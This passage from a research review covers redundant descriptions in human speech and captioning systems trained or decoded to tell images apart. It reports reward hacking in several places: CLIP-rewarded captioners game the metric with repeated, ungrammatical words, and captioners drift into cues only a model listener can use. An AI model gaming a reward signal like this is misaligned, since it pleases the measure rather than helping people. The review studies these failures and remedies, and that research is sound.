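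Speakers in this experiment were more likely to say "pug" than "chihuahua", and the best-fitting model included a penalty for word length. So the near-zero penalties that Degen and colleagues estimated for adjectives don't apply to all language. A captioner that wrote "dalmatian" in every caption would add no words but would still differ from how these people spoke.

### Whether the extra word helps the listener

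In all three of these experiments by Degen and colleagues, listeners clicked on the wrong picture less than 1% of the time. With so few errors, we can't tell from accuracy whether the redundant words helped. Any benefit or harm has to be measured by how quickly or easily listeners found the target, and the studies have conflicting results on this.

Engelhardt and colleagues reported in 2011 that redundant adjectives hindered listeners. As Tourtouri and colleagues describe the experiment, people looked at just two objects while the researchers recorded their brain activity. An adjective of colour or size was redundant if the objects had different shapes and necessary if they had the same shape. The redundant adjectives produced a larger response resembling the N400, an electrical signal that is stronger when a word is harder to fit into its context. Degen and colleagues add that redundant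 adjectives also made listeners slower to identify the target, and that size words slowed them more than colour words.

In 2013, Davies and Katsos also found that people rated longer descriptions lower and took longer to respond to them. The adjectives in these descriptions were evaluative or described size, and such words tend to imply a comparison with another object of the same kind. The researchers had also chosen objects that people in an earlier test described without any adjective. They had therefore picked cases in which a redundant word would sound odd.

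By contrast, Arts and colleagues found in 2011 that people identified objects faster after redundant descriptions. Paraboni and colleagues had found a similar benefit in 2007, and Rubio-Fernandez later found one for redundant colour words. In 2015, Tourtouri and colleagues measured brain responses to instructions such as "Find the yellow bowl", using displays of six objects. When there was only one bowl, the redundant "yellow" caused no extra difficulty, and the noun after it was easier to process. But in those displays the bowl was also the only yellow object, so listeners could guess the noun as soon as they heard the adjective. When there were two bowls, another object was also yellow, so the adjective alone didn't identify the right bowl.

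Tourtouri and colleagues designed their 2019 experiment to remove such confounds. Every scene contained both an object that needed an adjective and one that didn't, and the instruction could be about either. They also varied how much uncertainty the adjective removed. They measured uncertainty as entropy. If the listener gives object $i$ a probability of $p_i$ of being the target, the entropy is

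$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With six equally likely objects, the listener's uncertainty is 2.58 bits. If two of the six are blue, hearing "blue" reduces it to 1 bit. If four are blue, 2 bits remain, so the noun has to resolve most of the uncertainty. The listener identifies the same object in both scenes, but sooner in the first. A reward that scores only the finished description doesn't capture this difference.

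The comparison used eye movements and a measure of mental effort. Listeners had an easier time with redundant adjectives, and also when the adjective removed more of the uncertainty. In a companion experiment, some speakers were more likely to add a redundant adjective when it removed more uncertainty than the necessary one did.

In *Rational Redundancy in Referring Expressions*, Tourtouri, Delogu and Crocker (2021) measured brain responses in two experiments with complex scenes. Their results partly supported the Gricean expectation that unnecessary words cause difficulty, and partly the view that such words help. They argue that the two views are compatible once one considers what speaker and listener both know, and that a redundant word helps to the extent that it reduces the listener's uncertainty about the target.

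Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the scenes and words tested. Redundant words hindered listeners when displays had only two objects, or when the words were size or evaluative adjectives, and helped mostly when they were colour words in fuller displays. Degen and colleagues speculate that a single principle explains both results: a redundant word is hard to process when listeners don't expect speakers to use it. The standard measure of this surprise is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. If speakers add redundant colour words about 78% of the time, hearing one carries about 0.4 bits of surprise, while a redundant size word, at 9%, carries about 3.5 bits. On this view, listeners have adapted to how people talk, so they have more difficulty with redundant words that speakers use less often.

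Several of the experiments, including the 2019 experiment and the one by Engelhardt and colleagues, used an adjective in every instruction and varied only whether the scene made it necessary. They therefore tested whether an unneeded "yellow" hinders the listener, but not whether leaving it out and saying only "Find the bowl" would have been quicker.

The other feature is when timing starts. Arts and colleagues timed people only after they had taken in the description, so the time the extra words took didn't count. In the drone study by Das and colleagues, whether full or short alerts came out faster depended on when timing started. A benefit measured after the description ends may be smaller or disappear for someone who has to read the whole description.

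### What listeners read into an extra word

A redundant word can also mislead. If a speaker says "the blue ball" when only one ball is in view, the listener may suspect that there is a second ball somewhere. Tourtouri and colleagues use this example to illustrate how redundancy could mislead listeners in the way that worried Grice. Psycholinguists call the listener's suspicion a contrastive inference, because the adjective seems to contrast the object with another of its kind.

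Sedivy and colleagues tested for this inference in 1999 by tracking where people looked. One display might contain a yellow comb, a pink comb, a yellow bowl and an unrelated object. A listener who assumes that adjectives mark contrasts should favour the yellow comb on hearing "the yellow…", since there is another comb but no other bowl. Listeners did look at the target sooner when it was part of such a pair. However, the instruction always followed another one about the same pair, so they may already have been attending to it. Two further experiments removed that problem and gave similar results, but they used words like "tall", which people tend to interpret by comparison anyway.

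The evidence for the inference is therefore stronger for size than for colour. This makes sense if listeners know that speakers rarely use "tall" redundantly but use colour words redundantly so often that "blue" is weak evidence of a second ball.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much typicality could matter. Suppose a reader can't see the picture and thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't a second banana. Suppose also that speakers say "yellow banana" 80% of the time when there is a second banana and 14% of the time (roughly the Dutch rate for typical colours) when there isn't. After reading "the yellow banana", the reader should believe in a second banana with probability $0.80/(0.80+0.14)$, or about 85%. If the banana is blue, and speakers name the colour every time when there is a second banana and about 75% of the time when there isn't, the probability rises from 50% to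 only about 57%.

If the description instead comes from a model that names the colour of everything, "yellow" carries no information about other bananas, so the right answer is still 50%. A reader used to human speakers would answer 85% anyway. The extra word is true and helps identify the picture, but it leaves the reader with a false belief. Readers might learn to discount such words after enough exposure to the model, but they would then also lose a cue that human speakers give them.

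Saying more than necessary does little harm when the speaker and listener can see the same objects. A listener who can see that there is only one banana will pick it anyway, and at worst will take slightly longer.

### Why speakers do it

Researchers have offered several explanations for why speakers say more than necessary. A model could reasonably copy this redundancy if speakers add words to help the listener, but perhaps not if they do it to save themselves effort.

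Degen and colleagues explain redundancy by graded, or noisy, word meanings. Their account works especially well for typicality, because "banana" is a poor fit for a blue banana and so the speaker adds "blue". But nobody knows exactly what determines how well a word fits. It might depend on how hard a property is to check, how much people agree about it, or how often a word has worked in the past. Agreement alone can't be the answer. People rate words for materials, such as "wooden", as even more objective than colour words, yet Sedivy found that speakers use them redundantly only about as often as size words.

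Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez proposed in 2022 that speakers plan a description around how the listener will search. Someone told to find "the star" among eight shapes will find it, but may have to inspect several. If only one shape is blue, "the blue star" lets them look straight at it. The extra word saves time without making the listener any more certain which shape is meant. Long and colleagues say a word has informational value if it resolves an ambiguity, and discriminatory value if it speeds the search.

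*Perceptual Discriminability Drives Overinformative Reference, But Colour Information is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2025) tests whether people are more likely to mention redundant features other than colour when those features are easy to perceive. A preliminary task identified colours and sounds that each of the 72 participants could tell apart easily, and others that the same person found hard to tell apart. Participants then watched three baseball bats fall one after another. They saw each bat's colour and heard its material when it hit the ground. Afterwards, they described one of the bats from memory to an imaginary colleague. One feature was always enough to identify it.

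The table shows how often a typical participant would add the redundant feature to a description, calculated from their regression. The absolute levels are uncertain, but the conditions differ clearly, except for the last two rows, which are close.

| Necessary feature | Redundant feature | Redundant feature is colour | Redundant feature is material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to perceive | Easy to perceive | 58% | 25% |
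| Easy to perceive | Easy to perceive | 34% | 11% |
| Easy to perceive | Hard to perceive | 31% | 10% |

People were most redundant when the necessary feature was hard to perceive and the extra one was easy. If they had simply mentioned whatever was easy to perceive, the first two rows would match. The visual-search account, extended to sound, predicts this pattern. So does the noisy-meanings account, because "wooden" is unreliable for a sound halfway between wood and metal. Giles and colleagues leave open whether speakers want an easy feature in every description or add one only when the necessary feature is unreliable.

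Neither account explains the gap between the two columns. The researchers had matched colour and material for difficulty, but colour still had about four times the odds. They suggest that speakers now favour colour generally because it has helped them so often, or that colour is simply more relevant to English speakers. The gap might also come from the difference between seeing and hearing, since participants always heard the material.

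Mayn and colleagues argue that speakers may also say more than necessary because they don't know whether a feature is unique. Pechmann similarly proposed in 1989 that people begin to speak before they have finished looking, and start with something obvious. Long and colleagues cite a 2017 eye-tracking study by Davies and Kreysa. In simple displays, 83% of descriptions were informative enough although the speaker never looked directly at the rival object, compared with 53% in complex displays. Speakers take in a good deal without looking straight at it, but less as the scene fills up, so doubt could explain part of the effect of crowded displays. It is a less convincing explanation when the screen shows three pins, because anyone can see at a glance that only one is small.

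One explanation is that speakers mention colour because it catches their eye or out of habit, regardless of the listener. Some evidence supports a role for salience. Degen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the usual preference for colour disappeared when size differences were very noticeable and colour differences were barely visible. They also cite *Color in Reference Production* (Viethen, van Vessem and colleagues, 2017), but it provides weaker support. Speakers did use colour less when the colours were similar, but mostly because similar colours are hard to name. Making the size differences more noticeable had no effect.

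Other results count against pure self-interest. People in the experiments by Long and colleagues took longer to name a colour in a many-coloured display than in a one-coloured one, yet many-coloured displays are where they add colour words, so they are not just saying what comes most easily. In two earlier experiments described by Tourtouri and colleagues, speakers also became more redundant when they believed the listener had a demanding task, such as a surgical operation or learning to set an alarm clock.

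Long and colleagues propose a compromise in which speakers name the contrasts they notice, without working out what this particular listener needs. The routine takes little effort, and speakers have learned it because it usually helps. If they are right, human redundancy is a good guess about what the listener needs, and it will sometimes be wrong. The proposal also makes the argument over motives less important, since a habit can serve the listener without the speaker thinking about it.

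### People as the standard for a model

The shortest sufficient phrase is the wrong standard for judging whether a model's description contains too much information. By that standard, most human descriptions of the small blue pin would be faulty, including some that probably made the pin easier to find. The standard is easy to compute, and some early programs for generating referring expressions were designed to meet it.

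Matching people on average wouldn't be enough either. The Incremental Algorithm, which Dale and Reiter published in the 1990s, goes through properties in a fixed order and keeps any that rules out at least one remaining distractor. If colour comes before size, it produces redundant colour words but no redundant size words. People also add colour more often than size, but Degen and colleagues point out that the asymmetry is much smaller in people, and that the algorithm does the same thing every time. A captioner that always named the colour would behave much like people on small blue pins, where they name it three times out of four. On red tomatoes, where people name the colour about one time in seven, it would be clearly overinformative by human standards.

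A fair test gives the model and people the same targets and distractors, then compares how often each adds extra words in each case. People are less likely to add an extra word for size than for colour, in uniform scenes than in varied ones, and for typical colours than for strange ones. The test checks whether the model follows the same pattern. A model could use more words than people overall and still pass much of this test if it added them in the same cases.

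Human speakers are an imperfect standard. They sometimes leave out the colour of a yellow banana even when the listener needs it, and they may mention colour partly out of habit. The speakers in these experiments were also describing pins and fruit to someone who could see the same objects. Captions for blind readers serve a different purpose, for which the rates of extra detail in these experiments are probably too low.

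## Captioning systems built to tell images apart

Researchers started building distinctive captioners because ordinary ones gave too little detail. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that about half the captions from conventional systems were exact copies of captions in the training data. In *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues searched COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, for the 1,000 pairs of similar images whose machine captions overlapped most. In 539 of those pairs, the captioner wrote the same caption for both images, so a listener couldn't tell which image was meant.

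The first systems designed to make captions less vague changed how the captioner chose words, but not how it was trained. Later systems added distinctiveness to the training reward. Neither group was designed to address overinformative captions, so their experiments provide mostly indirect evidence about them.

### Choosing words at generation time

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a speaker for a reference game with two clip-art scenes. An ordinary captioner, which sees only the target, proposes 100 descriptions. For each one, a listener model estimates the probability that a listener would choose the target over the distractor. The system then outputs the description with the highest combined score:

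$$\text{score}(u) = S_0(u)^{\lambda}\; L_0(o^* \mid u)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $S_0(u)$ is the captioner's probability of writing $u$, and $L_0(o^* \mid u)$ is the listener's probability of choosing the target. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only the listener's probability counts, to 1, where only the naturalness of the description counts.

Andreas and Klein explain, in Grice's terms, that the listener score keeps the system from saying too little and the captioner score keeps it from saying too much. But the captioner score, like the KL penalty in training, penalises improbable descriptions, not long ones.

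The trade-off also has the same form. Raising every score to the power $1/\lambda$ doesn't change which description wins, and it turns the score into $S_0(u)\,L_0(o^* \mid u)^{(1-\lambda)/\lambda}$. The weight $\lambda$ therefore acts like a penalty weight $t = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Andreas and Klein settled on $\lambda = 0.02$, which makes $t$ about 0.02. Wright and Suhr used the same value of $t$ in their training runs ten years later. At that setting, a description that the captioner is ten times less likely to write still wins if it raises the logarithm of the listener's probability by 0.047. The redundant "blue" in "the small blue pin" raised it by 0.18.

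This weak restraint did no visible harm in these games. People picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% when they read the captioner's unfiltered descriptions. When the two scenes differed by only one object, the figures were 68% and 53%. People rated the descriptions as fluent as the captioner's own, at 4.8 out of 5.

The most distinctive descriptions weren't noticeably longer. For one pair of scenes, the system wrote "a hamburger on the ground" with $\lambda$ at 0, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2. It could be both distinctive and brief because its listener model received the distractor as input. When describing one scene, it mentioned a baseball bat with one distractor and a snake with another.

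Vedantam and colleagues did without a separate listener. Their method runs one captioner on both images and favours words that the captioner would write for the target but not for the distractor. Each possible next word $w$ gets the score

$$\ln p(w \mid \text{target}) - (1-\lambda)\,\ln p(w \mid \text{distractor})$$

and the search looks for the caption with the highest total. The table gives the scores of three made-up words.

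| Next word | Probability for target | Probability for distractor | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the target much better | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Suits both images equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Makes almost no sense for either | 0.001 | 0.00005 | −6.91 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

When $\lambda$ is 0.3, the value that Vedantam and colleagues used for photographs, a distinguishing word raises the total and a shared word lowers it. The method therefore penalizes words that don't separate the two images, but not extra words that do. When $\lambda$ is 0, the near-nonsense word scores highest because only the ratio between the two probabilities counts. The word is twenty times likelier for the target, even though the captioner would hardly ever write it for either image. A caption made of such words scores as highly distinctive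 but means little to a person. Vedantam and colleagues found that sentences became incoherent at low values of $\lambda$, with repetitions such as "green green green".

At 0.3, the captions helped people a great deal. On pairs of photographs that only looked alike, people chose correctly 89.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for ordinary captions. On pairs that also had similar captions, success rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 74.1%. Many of the new captions replaced one detail with another instead of adding one. For example, "A baseball player swinging a bat at a ball" became "Kids playing baseball in a field with a fence", which is also nine words long.

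When the distractor was a random image, the method produced less relevant and less grammatical captions. An ordinary caption would usually have been enough to tell two unrelated pictures apart, so the extra pressure to be distinctive could improve little.

Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, applied the RSA model to captions one character at a time. Each step has about 30 possible characters, instead of about 20,000 possible words, so the program can evaluate every option.

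They illustrate the reasoning with two buses, only one of them red. Suppose a literal speaker calls the red one "bus" half the time and "red bus" the other half, and always calls the other one "bus". A listener who knows this and hears "bus" gives the red bus a probability of only one third, because a speaker who meant it would have said "red bus" half the time. A speaker who chooses in proportion to the listener's probabilities then says "red bus" three-quarters of the time. If the speaker first raises those probabilities to the fifth power, as in their captioning experiments, the share rises above 99%. When speakers mention a detail more often, listeners infer more from its absence, so a speaker who wants to be understood has to mention it too.

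The pressure to be distinctive fades as the caption goes on, because the program carries forward the listener's estimate of which image is the target from each character to the next. Once that estimate is nearly certain, the captioner produces text as it ordinarily would, but the sentence doesn't end at that point.

In tests with ten similar images, the method raised communicative success from 48.9% to 68.0%, but the listener was another captioner and no people took part.

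### Captions that inform a model but not a person

A model listener is a poor substitute for a human one in this task. Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023) measured the gap in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*. Their method, PICL, builds a caption piece by piece while CLIP scores each partial caption against all ten images in the contrast set. They compared it with the methods of Vedantam and colleagues and Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, which they rebuilt around the same captioner. For each method, they picked the weight that gave the best results with a separate listener model, ALBEF. Three people then used each method's captions to try to find each of 100 target images.

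| Source of captions | ALBEF's success | People's success | People's fluency rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.80 |
| Method of Cohn-Gordon and colleagues | 64.3% | 50.7% | 2.87 |
| Method of Vedantam and colleagues | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.59 |
| The same, with a weight that favours fluency | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.54 |
| PICL | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.07 |
| Human writers | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.76 |

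ALBEF did equally well with PICL's captions and with those from the method of Vedantam and colleagues, but people did 12 points better with PICL's. When the researchers changed the weight to make the captions from Vedantam and colleagues' method more fluent, ALBEF's success fell by 4 points and people's rose by almost 10. The lesson for training is that a weight which looks best to a model listener can be well past the best point for people. (PICL's own lead over the more fluent version is only two points, too small to mean much with about 300 answers per method.)

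Researchers call this problem language drift or codebooking. Fried and colleagues tried to prevent it by using a listener that had a different design from CLIP and was trained on human descriptions, but this wasn't enough.

The human writers had seen the distractors, and their descriptions worked far better than any machine's, though some were long. For a photograph of library shelves, PICL produced "A wall of books in a library blurred by lights." The human description is two sentences long and mentions "two thin banks of lights at the top right corner". A listener choosing among ten nearly identical pictures may need that much detail.

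The gap between models and people can appear even when the captioner hasn't been trained to be distinctive. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) used an ordinary captioner, ClipCap, to describe single frames from videos. A listener then had to pick out each frame from ten in the same scene. When CLIP was the listener, it succeeded 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and only 17.4% with human ones, although the human writers had seen the other frames and ClipCap hadn't.

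The researchers then gave people a subset of the frames, chosen so that CLIP was right on exactly half of them with ClipCap's captions. With the same captions, people were right on 12.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. With human captions, people reached 54.3% and CLIP 16.3%. ClipCap's captions were often vague or wrong, but they contained cues that CLIP could use and people couldn't. This may be partly because both models process images with CLIP's image encoder. The researchers tested only this one pairing.

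ClipCap's captions averaged 11.4 tokens, while the human captions averaged 23.2. The shorter captions were the ones that didn't help people, so a length limit would not have made them more useful.

### Putting distinctiveness into the training reward

Methods that choose distinguishing words at generation time mostly need the distractor images, which a program captioning a photograph for an unknown reader doesn't have. A captioner can instead be trained on many contrast sets, so that it later needs only the target image.

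Liu and colleagues trained a captioner on a sum of two rewards. One was CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image, which gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the collection. The other, which they call a self-retrieval reward, compares the target with whichever distractor in the training batch fits the caption best:

$$r = -\max(0,\; m - s_0 + s_{\max})$$

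Here $s_0$ is the caption's similarity to the target, $s_{\max}$ is its similarity to that distractor, and $m$ is a fixed margin. Unlike the logarithmic reward that Dessì and colleagues used later, $r$ reaches its maximum of zero once the target leads by $m$, so further detail cannot raise it. CIDEr also tends to fall when a caption adds phrases that no human caption contains, so the combined reward discourages detail that isn't needed to distinguish the target from the nearest distractor.

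With equal weights on the two rewards, the share of captions that retrieved the right image first rose from 27.5% to 33.0%, as measured by the same retrieval model that had supplied one of the rewards. The share of unique captions rose from 62% to 72%. The earlier captioner had written "A vase with flowers sitting on a table" for two different photographs, while the new one mentioned red flowers, a white vase or a garden.

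The captions also became more like human ones. With a moderate weight on self-retrieval, their CIDEr score rose from 112.7 to 117.1, as one would expect if the captioner had been too vague to begin with. Quadrupling that weight undid most of the gain, leaving the score at 113.7.

Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of distractors matters. They got the best results with images that ranked between 100th and 1,000th in similarity to a caption. The closest images often fitted the caption as well as the target did, so even a good caption can fail to separate the target from them.

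Adding detail and contrasting images can be separate aims. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* combines them in one retrieval reward, but *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* (2020) splits them. One part of its training objective contrasts the target with similar images. The other part emphasises particular words, and the paper credits it with making the captioner add more fine-grained phrases.

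### Rewards for similarity alone

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used CLIP's similarity score alone as the reward, without human captions or distractors. This is not strictly a distinctiveness reward, but it made captions more distinctive by CLIP's measure. CLIP ranked the right image first for 42.5% of the captions, compared with 20.9% for a captioner trained on CIDEr and 29.5% for human captions.

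Training with CLIP as the reward badly damaged the captions' language. For a picture of planes at an airport, the CIDEr-trained captioner produced ten words, "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIP-trained captioner produced twenty, ending in "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The CIDEr score was 124.9 for the first captioner and 11.2 for the second.

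To fix this, Cho and colleagues taught CLIP's text encoder to recognise bad grammar by showing it human captions with words repeated, removed or shuffled. They then added a grammar score to the reward. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is back to ten words and mentions the wet ground, a detail the CIDEr-trained captioner had missed. Retrieval fell to 35.8%, still well above the rate for human captions. People preferred the new captions in 51% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained captioner's in 31%, with the rest tied. However, these comparisons didn't test whether people could find an image from its caption.

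In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) confirmed the damage with their own captioners. They report that rewards based on CLIP similarity produce "significantly longer captions" with repeated words and faulty grammar. They give no lengths, but captions averaged 11.2 repeated words with the plain CLIP reward, compared with 1.4 with a CIDEr reward. PAC-S, a CLIP-like score tuned on cleaner data, did less harm, averaging 5.1 repeated words. One caption produced with the PAC-S reward describes Big Ben and mentions three times that it is night.

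Formal models of communication do not settle whether a listener model would reward a speaker for repeating itself. These results suggest that CLIP can reward repetition, at least when similarity is the only reward. Moratelli and colleagues describe the captioners as hacking the metric within a few training steps.

Their remedy, Self-Cap, collects the faulty captions that such training produces, retrains CLIP to treat them as mismatches, and uses the retrained model to supply the reward. Repetitions fell to 2.6 per caption, and CIDEr rose from 1.1 with the plain CLIP reward to 81.4. CLIP still ranked the right image first for 47.1% of the captions, compared with 25.7% for the CIDEr-trained captioner, so most of the repetition was not needed to make captions distinctive. Self-Cap's reward also has no distractors, so at least part of the problem came from CLIP's insensitivity to grammar rather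 than the lack of a contrast set.

In principle, distractors should give some protection. The distinctiveness reward of Dessì and colleagues can be written as

$$R = s_0 - \ln\left(e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}\right)$$

and a similarity reward keeps only the first term. Suppose some phrase makes a text look more like a caption in general, and so adds the same amount to its score with every image. A similarity reward rises by that amount. In $R$, the second term rises equally and cancels it. A phrase that fits only the target still gains under both rewards, and so might a second mention of it.

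In practice, the choice of reward can make little difference. Dessì and colleagues trained the same captioner with each of three rewards and tested how often CLIP could use its captions to pick the target out of 100 images. CLIP succeeded 85.2% of the time with the similarity reward, 85.3% with the reward for success or failure, and 86.2% with the logarithmic distinctiveness reward. One likely reason is that CLIP learned its similarity scores by separating matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones, so the scores already reflect a comparison with other images.

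Fried and colleagues found a far larger effect. When they removed the distractors from PICL, ALBEF's success rate dropped from 77.3% to 57.5%, hardly better than with an ordinary captioner. But PICL normally generates captions using nine distractors that closely resemble the target, whereas the captioner in the three-reward comparison had 99 random distractors and no access to them. A contrast set seems to matter much more when its images are hard to tell apart and the captioner has access to them.

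### DiscriTune and its test with people

Dessì and colleagues' full method, DiscriTune, continues training ClipCap with this distinctiveness reward. They chose the 40-token limit after noticing that most captions were much shorter, so it probably cut off few captions.

On COCO, CLIP used the captions to pick out the target among 100 images. Its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 84.8% after training, compared with 76.3% for human captions. CLIP had also supplied the training reward, so this gain mainly confirms that the training worked. BLIP, a captioner that doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, also improved.

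The second set of training images came from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of web pictures paired with their alt-text, the short descriptions attached to them on web pages. With this set, CLIP's success rose from 82.5% to 94.4%, while CIDEr fell from 87.2 to 55.3. From those two results alone, one might suspect that the captioner had drifted into a code that only CLIP could use.

Dessì and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers, who read a caption and tried to pick the image it described from a set of ten. Each set contained one of 500 images from the collection and nine close visual neighbours, excluding near-duplicates. The workers were right 36.2% of the time with ClipCap's captions, 42.8% with the original alt-text and 47.6% with DiscriTune's captions.

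If each figure rests on 500 answers, the 11.4-point gain over ClipCap is more than three times the standard error. The reward helped people, even though it came from a model and the training distractors were random. The 4.8-point lead over the human text is much less certain, because it is only about one and a half times the standard error.

The human text was also easy to beat, because people had written it to go with a web page, not to help anyone pick out a picture. For one image, the human text is "digital art selected for the #", while DiscriTune's caption is "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The writers in the PICL experiment, who knew the distractors and were trying to distinguish the target, beat every machine by at least 16 points.

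In the same researchers' earlier test with video frames, ClipCap's captions were almost useless to people, but here they did much better than chance. The contrast sets probably explain most of the difference. Neighbouring video frames can differ only in the position of a hand, which a general caption would rarely mention, whereas pictures that merely resemble each other usually differ in something a plain description would include.

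Dessì and colleagues then looked at which words were most typical of each type of caption. The reward had replaced vague or abstract words with words for things that can be seen. DiscriTune's top ten adjectives were mostly colours, such as "red", "green", "blue" and "pink", along with "denim". ClipCap's included "trendy", "funny" and "general", and the human list began with "new", "other" and "musical". The nouns followed the same pattern, with "forest", "dress" and "lake" for DiscriTune and "view", "illustration" and "premiere" for ClipCap.

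Colour words are also the words people most readily add when they don't need to, and White and colleagues' trained speakers overused them. They probably weren't redundant in this test, because the nine other pictures were similar in most other ways, but many would have been redundant among nine unrelated pictures. The human test used only similar pictures, so it can't show how much of DiscriTune's detail would be redundant when the pictures are easier to tell apart.

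CIDEr fell when the captioner was tested on its own collection, but not when it was tested on another. When Dessì and colleagues had the version trained on Conceptual Captions describe COCO images, it scored 53.2, compared with 37.0 for ClipCap. The captioner had moved away from the style of alt-text and towards plain descriptions like those COCO's human writers produce. Scores also rose more on descriptions written to replace an image (from 12.8 to 17.2) than on captions written to accompany one (from 9.2 to 9.4). So the extra detail partly matched what people write when the reader can't see the picture.

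DiscriTune's captions stayed fluent, and Dessì and colleagues noticed no problem with repetition. They credit the fluent language models they started from. They also used a learning rate, the size of each training step, ten times smaller than the one Moratelli and colleagues used. The distractors may also have helped, since captioners trained on similarity alone fared worse, but no experiment here changed only the distractors and compared fluency.

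Harder distractors in training didn't help much. When ten of the 99 were close neighbours of the target, CLIP's success on COCO rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7, and success on Conceptual Captions dropped slightly. Dessì and colleagues suspect that harder distractors make the captioner fit the quirks of one listener, and they suggest switching between several listener models during training.

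### Detail, length and the reader's effort

Dessì and colleagues don't report caption lengths, so it is unknown whether DiscriTune made captions longer. A list of typical adjectives can't settle this, because a captioner could swap one adjective for another, as in "a red dress" and "a trendy dress", without using more words. Liu and colleagues cut the human captions they trained on to 16 words, which would have discouraged long captions whatever the reward favoured.

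Overlap with human captions is no better a guide to overinformativeness. For a photograph of cyclists in a street, the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained with the grammar score mentions a "blue sign", which none of the human captions mention. The version trained without the grammar score adds "motion stance". Neither phrase raises the caption's CIDEr score, which measures this overlap. A reader who can't see the street might be glad to know about the sign but couldn't use "motion stance", and a reader who only wants to know that people are cycling needs neither phrase.

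None of these experiments reports how long people took to find the image. The DiscriTune test had no time limit, and the PICL test paid workers a fixed amount per caption. Two captions that led people to the right picture equally often counted as equally good, even if one took twice as long to read. The fluency ratings come closest to measuring effort, but a fluent caption can still be far too long. PICL's captions scored 4.07 for fluency, compared with 4.80 for the ordinary captioner's, while their success rate was 17 points higher.

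A simple way to test for overinformativeness directly would have been to remove one detail at a time from a distinctive caption and give the shorter versions to new listeners. If removing a detail changed neither their success nor their speed, that detail might be unnecessary, at least for that contrast set.

A caption can also be wrong about an image and still help someone pick it out. One of DiscriTune's captions wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, but it also mentioned the avatar's pink nose, which was enough for a person to choose the right image. The mistake did no harm in a reference game, but it would have misled someone relying on the caption in place of the picture.

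False detail has become a larger concern as captions have grown richer and researchers have begun rewarding long, complete ones. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that asking a model for more detail can make it invent things, and describes the goal as covering fine visual evidence without adding anything unsupported. *Re³Cap* uses retrieval in a new way, to check captions for errors. It retrieves descriptions once with the image and once with the caption, and treats differences between the two sets as signs that the caption has invented or omitted something. This comparison can catch a missing or false detail, but not a true detail that the reader doesn't need.

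## Training experiments that change the reward in reference games

Few of the captioning experiments changed only the reward, and hardly any reported how long the captions became. Wright and Suhr did both. They trained the same speaker under several reward rules and with two kinds of listener model, then had people act as listeners and recorded the number of words, the success rate and the time taken. Unlike most of the trained captioners, this speaker can see the distractors, which are the other things in the same photograph.

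### The speaker and the two listeners

The speaker is Molmo-7B-D, a version of Molmo with about seven billion parameters. In each training round, it receives a photograph with a red box around the target and writes a description. A listener model then tries to locate the target from that description.

The ordinary listener is another copy of Molmo, which reads a description and points to a spot in the photograph. In Wright and Suhr's outcome-only runs, it read the whole description and pointed once. In their other runs, it pointed after every word, having read only the description up to that word.

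The gaze listener predicts where a person would look at each word of a description. Wright and Suhr built it by training Molmo on 16,982 eye-tracking recordings of people listening to short, human-written descriptions of objects in photographs. They paired each word with the last place the person looked before the next word began, allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing. On recordings not used in training, the predicted gaze ended on the target 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze model.

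### How each rule rewards a word

Let $g_t$ be the place where the listener looks or points after word $t$, with $g_0$ as the starting place. Let $b$ be the box around the target, $d(g,b)$ the distance from a place to the box, and $r_t$ the reward for word $t$. Wright and Suhr compared four rules:

- Final hit: every word gets $r_t = 1$ if the listener's last place is inside $b$, and 0 otherwise. With the ordinary listener, which points once at the end, this is a plain outcome reward.
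- Any hit: every word gets $r_t = 1$ if $g_k$ is inside $b$ for any $k$, and 0 otherwise.
- Before first hit: if the listener first reaches the box at word $\tau$, then $r_t = 1$ for $t \le \tau$ and for the marker that ends the description. All other words get 0.
- Shaping: each word gets the share of the original distance that it removes, $r_t = \dfrac{d(g_{t-1},b) - d(g_t,b)}{d(g_0,b)}$.

The table shows the rules applied to a made-up case. The listener starts 100 pixels from the man in the pink shirt, reaches him at the word "pink", and moves off him again in response to the word "left".

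| Word | Distance from box | Final hit | Any hit | Before first hit | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| in | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pink | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| shirt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| looking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| (end marker) | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

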